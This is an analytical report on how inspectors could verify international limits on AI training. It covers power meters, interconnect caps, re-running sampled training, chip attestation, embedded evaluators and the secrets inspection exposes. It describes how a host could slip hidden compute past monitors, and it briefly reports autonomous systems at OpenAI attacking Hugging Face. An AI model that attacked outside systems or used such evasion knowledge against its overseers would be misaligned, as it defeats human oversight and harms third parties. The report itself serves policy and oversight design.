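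People on site would have to watch the host's machines while making the reference, and repeat the recording on several days, because a reference from a single day flagged 29% of the same work on other days. They would also have to run some training themselves every so often to check that the alarm still went off. A genuine alarm would only mean that the chip had done something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in IAEA safeguards, which leads to questions rather than directly to an accusation.

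### How much computing a power meter can miss

Compute accounting also requires knowing how much work the chips did. Inspectors can't infer this from power use alone, because the same amount of energy can correspond to very different amounts of computing. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies and the voltage, all of which the host controls.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates the maximum amount of hidden work that a perfect power meter could not rule out, based on measurements of Nvidia A100 chips and assuming the declared work really took place. In the worst case, this was 116% of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule designed to evade the meter could hide at least 41%. The figure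 fell to 5.9% when inspectors could repeat the declared work on the same hardware and the paper's other restrictions applied.

For the example data centre, 5.9% of full capacity is about 1.9 × 10^26 operations a year, enough for nearly two forbidden runs. The true figure may be lower, because the calculation combines the worst-case value of each quantity, and a real job may never reach all of them at once. Inspectors still could not tell from a power meter alone what the chips are being used to train, but the meter becomes much more useful once they have another way to confirm the declared work.

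### Limits on traffic between chips

Inspectors could also make a large training run impractical instead of trying to recognise one. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow connections to the outside.

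If a model has a trillion weights and each correction to a weight takes two bytes, a group of chips in ordinary training would have to exchange about 2 terabytes with the other groups at every step. Over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, each exchange would take about four and a half hours, and a large run needs many thousands of steps. The same connection could easily carry 100,000 tokens a second, even with the roughly 200 bytes of formatting that Cankaya and colleagues estimate commercial services add to each token.

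This method reveals less of the host's secret information than the others in this section. Scher and Thiergart think that small changes to existing equipment would be enough, and inspectors would not have to see any code. They would have to check the cables and make sure that nobody had added a faster connection, which is a much more familiar task for a resident inspector than interpreting an electrical signal.

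But researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, and each advance would force inspectors to tighten the limit. A single group of chips can also train a model on its own. At the speeds in the example, 128 chips would need about 62 years to perform 10^26 operations but only seven and a half months to perform 10^24, so the method suits a high ceiling much better than a low one. The host also couldn't use the divided chips for large runs that the agreement allows, so it would have to set aside other chips for those and let inspectors monitor them differently.

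### Re-running samples of a declared run

The most direct way to check a declared training run is to repeat part of it, as Shavit proposed in 2023. The procedure has four steps:

1. During the run, the host regularly saves a copy of the weights, along with the code and data it used since the last copy. It gives the inspectors a hash of each.
2. Inspectors later choose some of the intervals between copies at random.
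3. A computer cluster that both sides trust loads the weights from the start of an interval and repeats the training.
4. Inspectors learn whether the result matches the weights that the host saved at the end.

A match is good evidence that the host did this work with this data. This makes it hard for the host to enter a harmless job in the register while using the chips for something else.

The trusted cluster can be small. With 1,000 chips, it could repeat 1% of the example run in another 29 days. The chance of finding a false interval depends on how often the host saves the weights. If the host saved them every hour, the run would have about 694 intervals, and the cluster could repeat seven. If 1% of the intervals were false, the chance of finding one would be about 7%. If the host saved them every minute, the cluster could repeat 417 intervals, and the chance would be over 98%, but the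 host would have to store nearly 42,000 very large files.

Repeating a calculation on AI chips does not always give exactly the same numbers, because small rounding errors depend on the order in which the chips add numbers. Inspectors therefore have to accept a near match, which leaves a host some room to cheat. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data written specially to pass such a check as another unsolved problem. Re-running declared work also cannot reveal work that the host never declared, so inspectors would still need power readings or network taps to check whether the declared jobs account for the chips' time.

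The cluster may be the hardest part. It would hold the weights and training data of a leading model, so the host must be sure nothing leaks and the inspectors must be sure the host has not rigged it. Scher and Thiergart say this would be hard to achieve. Engineers have begun building parts of such a system. According to amodo, whose parent firm also provided the chip for Kimpson's experiment, the firm is working on a pilot with network taps and a rack of H200s. A startup called Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes both its failures and its successes. The newsletter gave no results for either project.

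### Chips that report on their own work

Inspectors would need far fewer sensors if the chips themselves kept a reliable record. In the usual design, a chip starts only with approved software and then uses a secret key to sign a statement of which code and data it is running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a 2025 design study, proposes putting a second, secure processor beside each AI chip and describes how these processors could issue receipts for each piece of work. A chain of receipts would show how the host had produced a finished model, and inspectors could use an automatic check to find out whether the model met the rules without seeing the model itself.

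Current chips offer something much weaker. Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations, memory use and network traffic, but Ansari considers them the least secure basis for inspection. They are meant for finding faults, and the chip's own control software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. But Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the second processor in under two years, then add it to existing chips.

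Baker and colleagues expect this approach eventually to have the smallest margin of error of any they examined. Their main concern is that inspectors would have to trust the chip's supplier. A Chinese inspector would have to believe a signed statement from a chip that an American company designed, and an American inspector might one day face the same problem with a Chinese chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single technique can rule out a hidden flaw planted by a very capable adversary, and nobody can repair such a flaw after the chip is delivered. This risk may be a stronger reason to use simple instruments, with people guarding them, than any shortcoming of the chips' current counters.

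### A threshold that loses its meaning

Even if all these methods work, the amount of computation used to train a model matters less every year. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this on 4 December and attributed it to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. A treaty with a ceiling at that level would have permitted most of the 2026 Claude models.

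Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would need, two years later,

10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

The older estimate that Scher and Thiergart used, a tenfold gain in two years, would give 10^25. Under either estimate, inspectors would have to look for much smaller runs, and the table shows the sizes for the chips in the example.

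| Size of run | Where the figure comes from | Chips needed for 30 days | Share of the example data centre's yearly computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | The revoked American order | 96,000 | 8% |
| 10^25 | The European Union's AI Act | 9,600 | 0.8% |
| 2.8 × 10^24 | Equal to 10^26 after two years of sixfold gains | 2,700 | 0.2% |
| 10^24 | Ban proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues | 960 | 0.08% |

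Inspectors who can account for 95% of a data centre's computing could rule out only the first of these runs. As the threshold falls, inspectors therefore need better instruments at declared sites, and hidden sites become easier to build.

Governments could start with a lower ceiling. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models and that the company had recommended 10^25 since June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). With sixfold gains each year, a tenfold cut makes up for about 15 months of progress. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would go much further, banning training above 10^24 FLOPs and requiring approval and monitoring for anything above 10^22. They acknowledge that models trained at a fixed limit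 would keep improving, which is one reason they also want to restrict research.

Participants in a discussion on the forum LessWrong interpreted Anthropic's figures differently. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called them "really bad news" for agreements that depend on measuring compute, particularly since the totals include post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figures describe only "most" models, so the strongest could have used more. He estimated that a model like Anthropic's most capable one might still need about 10^26 operations, even with the newest methods. If he is right, a compute ceiling would still restrain the very largest projects for now. But the figures support the view that any fixed limit soon becomes outdated. If negotiators took five years over a treaty, as some arms control talks have, they might agree on a limit that was already too high to restrain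 much training.

### Where training ends and inference begins

Some researchers would rather limit a measure of the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. A lower loss means a better model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Unlike a count of operations, pretraining loss reflects better algorithms. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered it a step in the right direction for that reason.

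Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of post-training. Radar Digital reported that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think post-training alone could plausibly turn existing models into superhuman AI researchers. They still support a limit on loss as a start, but warn that companies could manipulate the number unless competent auditors read the training code and data.

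Post-training is also difficult for the instruments in the data centre. In reinforcement learning, now a major part of it, the model attempts a problem many times, a program grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Making the attempts is inference. As a rule of thumb, producing one token takes about two operations per weight, and learning from it takes about six. If the developer learns from only one attempt in ten, the cost for every ten tokens is

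10 × 2 = 20 operations per weight for the attempts

1 × 6 = 6 operations per weight for the learning

More than three-quarters of this "training" is then ordinary inference. The two parts can also run on different chips, or in different buildings, exchanging mainly text and updated weights. A power sensor on the chips that make the attempts would correctly show them doing inference. The slow connections that Scher and Thiergart propose would let the text out but delay each update of the weights.

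An agreement would have to say whether inference that produces training material for a new model counts towards the limit. If it does not, a host could put most of its computing outside the limit. If it does, inspectors have to distinguish a model that is answering customers from the same model producing material for its successor, and the computation on the chips can be identical. The two uses differ in what happens to the text afterwards, which inspectors would have to find out from the company's code and records.

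## What more could observers see from inside an AI company?

Observers inside an AI company could read its code, experiment logs and messages, and talk to the people who wrote them. They could therefore check compliance with rules that no instrument in a data centre can monitor.

The broadest proposal for such access is Whole-Lab Inspection, described in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (5 August 2026). The commentary credits the premise to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Under the proposal, the United States and China would admit each other's inspectors to their leading AI companies. Inspectors could enter offices and data centres, examine the hardware and question employees. They would also have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and compute records.

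Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and log every experiment, according to a commentary in AI Frontiers, so the host would mainly have to give the inspectors accounts. Nobody could read all of this material, so AI agents would search it and pass anything suspicious to a person. The commentary suggests using either the company's own agents or trusted outside ones. Both options are awkward between rivals, because a Chinese inspector who asks an American company's model to find that company's violations has to trust the model, and the company would be unlikely to want a Chinese model reading its files.

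### Rules that inspectors could check from the inside

The first rule in the proposal would restrict AI systems that design their own successors. Inspectors would start by checking whether the jobs that use the most compute serve research into greater capabilities. They could also limit how long AI agents work without a person, monitor how much compute the company uses to run models internally, and make sure no AI system starts a training run or approves a release by itself. The job logs should show who requested each agent's work and why.

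The second rule would limit post-training. Inspectors would compare a model's abilities before and after post-training. If the model had improved too much, they could block its release or forbid the training tasks that led to the improvement. They could also read the training data to see which skills it targets, such as coding or medical diagnosis. An agreement might then allow training for narrow scientific work and training that makes models harder to misuse, but prohibit training in other areas. Inspectors could also confirm that certain data centres can only run inference, and that a company can shut its models down quickly.

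According to AI Frontiers, detecting forbidden runs and research may be "largely trivial" with this access. That seems about right for a large training run at an inspected company, which would leave traces in several sets of records. But it seems optimistic for research, which may need few chips. The company controls the systems that produce the records, and researchers could discuss a forbidden idea on private phones. Inspectors would also need a definition of autonomous research that they could apply to engineers who use AI agents all day.

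Employees may therefore be more important than the logs. Take a violation that 50 employees know about, and give each a 5% chance of telling an inspector within a year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

With ten employees, it falls to 40%. These chances are not independent, because a company or government that frightens one employee into silence will probably frighten the others too. The calculation still shows how much depends on whether staff can talk to inspectors in private.

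### Classified projects

Inspectors at companies would not see the AI work that governments do themselves. If an agreement opened OpenAI and DeepSeek to inspectors but left out military and intelligence laboratories, the US or Chinese government could move the forbidden work into a classified project and refuse entry on national security grounds.

AI Frontiers argues that a large project would be hard to hide, because the two governments could compare chip producers' sales records with the chips at known projects. The commentary adds that a country would struggle to protect a secret project from theft anyway.

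This reply works better against a hidden project than against a known one that inspectors may not enter. Sales records might show that a defence ministry owns 200,000 chips. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier examples, the ministry could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks while inspectors still had no access to the site.

An agreement could instead cap the number of chips that each side keeps in closed sites. If the closed chips must be unable to perform 10^26 operations in a year, the cap would be

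10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 7,900 chips

For 10^25 operations, the cap would be about 800 chips. Armed forces would probably want far more than that for ordinary purposes such as analysing satellite images. The cap would also be only as reliable as the chip tracking behind it.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

The closest existing practice is testing by private American evaluators, who until recently worked mostly on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this was not enough. In the summer of 2026, autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the problem arose long before any final version existed. Many risks also depend on company procedures that testers cannot learn about from the model alone, such as whether monitors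 cover every model the company runs internally.

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check its safety commitments, report incidents and assess how it trains its models. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for other companies. He cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

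Gyges (2026) quoted the pledge and rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Gyges argued that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named, was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take back any authority it gave METR. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

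Anthropic's first partner under the pledge was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture has more staff than any nonprofit evaluator, but it also earns money by helping businesses use AI, including Anthropic's models. This is in tension with the conditions in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), where Anthropic asks evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially.

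That update, of 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company computers, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in them. The categories probably follow the two kinds of information Anthropic says it cannot make public: details that would help malicious actors, and commercial secrets such as how it trains its models and how much compute it uses.

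### What METR learned and what it could publish

METR published the first substantial findings from this kind of access on 5 November. It began the work on 12 August, so the study tests deep access in general more than the October terms. METR spent only eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

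METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Inspectors would have to ask a similar question under a limit on automated research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic made available, which includes figures on pre-training and reinforcement learning, the training compute spent in each area, test scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

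Access to recent internal models raised the estimated pace of progress from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had not sped up at all, apart from a single jump. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it saw the evidence.

Even so, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. If an agreement had limited Anthropic to 1.5 times its earlier pace, that range would have included both compliance and a serious violation, even though Anthropic was cooperating. Pace is therefore a poor thing for a treaty to limit. A ban on specific acts, such as letting an AI system start a training run without human approval, would be easier to check.

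METR and Anthropic also differed over a warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report that was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two organisations had read the same documents, and neither accused the other of cheating. Two hostile governments would have more trouble dealing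 with a result of 1.97 against a limit of 2.

The public saw much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list in general terms which important evidence was missing.

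These are better terms than METR had a few months earlier. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI had not used its review to change METR's conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

METR's November reports also bear on Gyges's criticism. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic, which is some evidence of its independence. Gyges's point about authority still stands, since METR has no legal power to enter, demand a document or make Anthropic act on a finding.

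### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that his company would also give independent evaluators access like that of employees. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR plans to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models,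 will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this arrangement to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of access in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI approves each staff member beforehand and decides on every request for more access. Transluce may not publish any result about a model that exists only inside OpenAI, but a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the full report. Transluce will also tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

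Transluce considers this access not comparable to an employee's, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's promise. Other researchers made the same complaint. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She thought interviews mattered because employees "help you find your blind spots". If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation.

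Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but also gives it early warning of what its staff have been saying.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concluded that it does not meet Altman's commitment. Both judgements seem fair for a first phase. By early December the four assessors appear to have published their terms but no findings.

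### Observers with the law behind them

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at nuclear sites in the late 1970s and extended the practice to every nuclear power plant after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Most sites have at least two resident inspectors. They walk through the plant, watch repairs, read the control room's logs and sit in on meetings.

Federal rules require the plant's owner to give the NRC's resident inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to the usual security and safety checks. Amodei asked for much the same access, but NRC inspectors have it by law. The owner also has to provide an office, and the staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The residents report to the NRC, which can fine the owner or order it to shut a reactor down, but they do not run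 the plant.

Large banks have also had resident examiners for decades. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. It and the Federal Reserve have kept teams of dozens of examiners at the biggest banks, compared with METR's six people at Anthropic.

| Observer | Access | Source of the right | What the public sees |
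|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to the company's own risk teams | Agreement with the company | Findings, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models and selected records | Agreement with the company | Findings on released models only |
| NRC resident inspectors | The plant, at any hour | Federal law | Most inspection reports, except on security |
| Bank examiners | All of the bank's affairs | Federal law | Very little, since examination reports are confidential |

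People who spend years among a company's staff may come to see things as the staff do, a risk known as capture. The NRC therefore normally moves its residents to another site after at most seven years. Bank regulators rotate the lead examiners of large banks about every five years, and a senior examiner may not work for the bank for a year after leaving the regulator. OpenAI's rules for its assessors also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

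Rotation has not solved the problem. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. He reported in 2009 that staff had described colleagues deferring to the banks they supervised. Embedded evaluators face similar pressure, perhaps more, because an AI company that dislikes a report can choose a different evaluator next time.

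Observers can also miss serious problems at the sites where they work. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had continued for years while NRC resident inspectors worked at the plant. Rust had been clogging filters in the building, but nobody worked out why. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office, although its regulators had around a hundred examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the trades out of reports to its regulator.

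Both failures show that inspectors can miss problems even when they have access to everything. JPMorgan steered its inspectors' attention elsewhere, while those at Davis-Besse missed the problem without being steered away from it. Inspectors at AI companies could also miss problems, because the evidence is in records that grow every hour and few outsiders know what is normal.

### Auditors and government evaluators

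The White House accord of September will soon bring in more private observers. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may start before the standards are set. The companies choose and pay these auditors, as they do their financial auditors.

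A discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer. That would bring American practice much closer to the NRC's. The draft has one Republican backer so far, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so the evaluators would probably not arrive before the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it at once. Anthropic has promised its own proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators, EconoTimes reported.

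### What foreign inspectors could take over

Much of the office routine would suit foreign inspectors. They could work on the host's computers in a room at the company, as METR does, so that they don't bring in equipment or copy files. They could also use the confirmation procedure that Apollo agreed with OpenAI. An inspector who hears something in a corridor would ask the host for a formal statement, and a false statement would itself breach the treaty.

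The right to report a refusal may be the most useful thing to copy. Apollo, METR and Transluce can all disclose that the company withheld something and explain how this weakened their conclusions. If a rival government learned that its inspectors could no longer see one cluster's job logs, it would have a warning even if it never found out what the logs contained. The monthly reports from Votkinsk, which both sides signed, served a similar purpose for missiles.

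Anthropic let METR read sensitive evidence and then kept it from the public, but this form of redaction would not work unchanged for foreign inspectors. They would report to officials at home, the people from whom the host most wants to keep its methods. The host would have to limit what inspectors see or what they may send to their own government. Either way, that government would have to accept a short verdict on trust, as the public has to with METR's. It might do so more readily than the public, since it chose the inspectors.

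Inspectors from a rival state would also have a different relationship with the host. METR (2026) reported in February that it uses codenames for unreleased models and limits which of its staff know about them. If it were careless, companies would stop inviting it. The rival state's inspectors would come under a treaty, whether or not the company liked them. They would be less likely to grow loyal to the host or hope for a job there. But they might be too quick to see a violation, and a host that wanted them gone could accuse them of spying.

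Qualified inspectors would also be harder to find. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that evaluators need expertise in the systems they assess and that repeating a test may require a model's weights, EconoTimes reported. METR's staff share a language and a professional background with the people they interview. Chinese inspectors in San Francisco and American inspectors in Hangzhou would need the same technical knowledge and a second language.

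Interviews would probably lose the most value if the inspectors came from a rival country. An American engineer who confides in METR may annoy their employer, but one who tells a Chinese official about a secret training run could be prosecuted for espionage, and a Chinese engineer who talked to an American would risk at least as much. If each employee's chance of speaking up falls from 5% to 0.1%, the chance of hearing about a violation that 50 people know of falls from 92% to about 5%. A treaty could require both governments to protect employees who talk to inspectors, but the employees would have to believe in that protection. If they didn't, inspectors would have to depend on records that the host keeps.

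## What secrets would a host expose, and how far can access rules limit the loss?

Foreign inspectors at an AI site would learn things unrelated to the agreement they came to check. Some would hardly matter, because satellites and company announcements already reveal them. Others could save a rival months of research or give it the finished model.

### What an inspector might learn

The table ranks the possible losses from least to most damaging, from the point of view of a company with foreign competitors.

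| What inspectors might learn | What a rival could do with it | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Site layout and power supply | Estimate the size of the site | Much of it is visible from outside |
| Number and type of chips | Judge how fast the host could expand, and where it is short | Owners often announce large purchases |
| Training schedule | Time its own releases, or rush to match a coming model | The information is out of date within months |
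| Security weaknesses | Break in later and take the rest | The host can repair them |
| Research methods | Get more out of the chips it already has | It needs chips and skilled staff to use them |
| Weights | Run the finished model | Newer models soon overtake it |

Knowing where the power lines, cooling equipment and chips are would also help anyone who wanted to attack the site.

The first two rows cover most of what an inspector would see in a data centre. Harack and colleagues think it exceedingly unlikely that an inspector using only their own senses would learn anything highly sensitive there, because the layout, the hardware and its connections are what they have come to examine. That seems right for the weights, but a little optimistic for the connections. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, says a monitor could learn how a leading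 company organises its training. The wiring between racks is part of that. Daley adds that a monitor might work out how quickly a country can bring more computing into use and which sites do national security work.

Armed forces would rank the losses differently. If they regard their chips as a crucial part of their military power, they will not want a rival to know where all the chips are. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep military hardware out of buildings that AI inspectors may have to enter. They also suggest sealing some chips in containers with monitoring equipment inside. Inspectors would check the containers once, and the host would then move them to a secret place. After that, the inspectors could no longer visit and would have to rely on the monitoring equipment.

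### Secrets that fit in a pocket

An American inspector at Votkinsk who had seen every part of an SS-25 would still have needed a missile factory to make one. A model is much easier to carry off. If it has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the file is

10^12 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

Model weights totaling about one terabyte fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. Copying them over an ordinary network connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about two and a quarter hours. A rival with enough chips could run the copy the same day.

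However, nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights. Photographing them with a hidden camera would take more than six years if the screen showed 5,000 bytes at a time and the camera took one picture a second. The weights can therefore leave only on a storage device or over a network, and guards and engineers can watch both.

Model weights would be the greater loss, but research ideas are harder to protect from an inspector who has permission to read them, because the inspector can remember them. An idea may be a better way of grading a model's attempts at a task, or the knowledge that an expensive approach failed. An inspector could read it on a screen in the morning and repeat it at the embassy that evening. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, an idea that doubles efficiency is worth about four and a half months of ordinary progress.

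### Why access that reassures also exposes

Governments faced the same problem with older weapons. They have seldom agreed to limit their arms, although arms are expensive and both sides would often be better off with fewer. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse inspections because the access that proves compliance can also show a rival how to defeat the host. The paper finds the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect.

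They set this out in a model with one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. If the attempt itself costs the host nothing, their condition is

λ + τ × (1 − λ) ≥ λ × G ÷ S

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors notice one that has not yet succeeded. G is what the host would gain from success, compared with its position if the deal collapsed, and S is the total that the two sides save by having the deal. The left-hand side is the chance that the host loses the deal, because a success would also soon become known.

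Suppose a secret effort has a 20% chance of success. Monitors need a 25% chance of noticing it if success is worth twice as much as the deal saves, and a 75% chance if success is worth four times as much. The gain from cheating on an AI agreement could be very large, which would raise the level of access monitors need.

Access also has an upper limit, because the host must be confident that its rival will not learn enough to gain more from attacking, or from winning an arms race, than from keeping the deal. A deal is possible only if the least access that deters cheating is no more than the most the host can safely allow. In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether each side was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

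The gap between the two limits depends on what is being restricted. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be severe if the forbidden activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, and if the host keeps other secrets in the same place. All of that applies to research and post-training at an AI company, but much less to counting chips in a commercial data centre.

The theory fits the historical record reasonably well. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies, because those limits would have required inspectors. The British navy feared that visitors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept such visits itself. The INF Treaty became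 possible after negotiators narrowed the inspectors' access. By then, Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals' secrecy mostly covered up waste and incompetence.

These arms races and the long dispute over Iraq account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and a government that wants to keep its weapons can always say that inspectors would be spies. It is hard to tell from the records how many of these agreements would have succeeded if inspection had been harmless.

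### Better analysis helps both the inspector and the spy

AI might ease the problem by finding violations in a small amount of harmless data, but Daley argues that it could also make the problem worse. A program that can find an undeclared training run in a data centre's power readings can use the same readings to work out how often the company starts new experiments. Reports of which chips are out of service can show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and published research, even a very narrow report may reveal when the next model is due.

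This could set off a cycle. A host that fears such inferences shares less data, so the rival becomes less certain that the host is complying. Critics in the rival's capital cite this uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the host more fearful. Daley illustrates the politics with the nuclear test ban negotiations of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors would have helped tell underground tests from earthquakes but could also have spied. The resulting treaty did not cover underground tests.

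The host also has to consider what the data it hands over today could reveal to a rival in five years. This worries Daley, though it may matter less for companies than for armed forces. Hardly anyone in 2031 will be interested in a training schedule from 2026, but a pattern showing how a military uses its computers in a crisis could remain useful for much longer.

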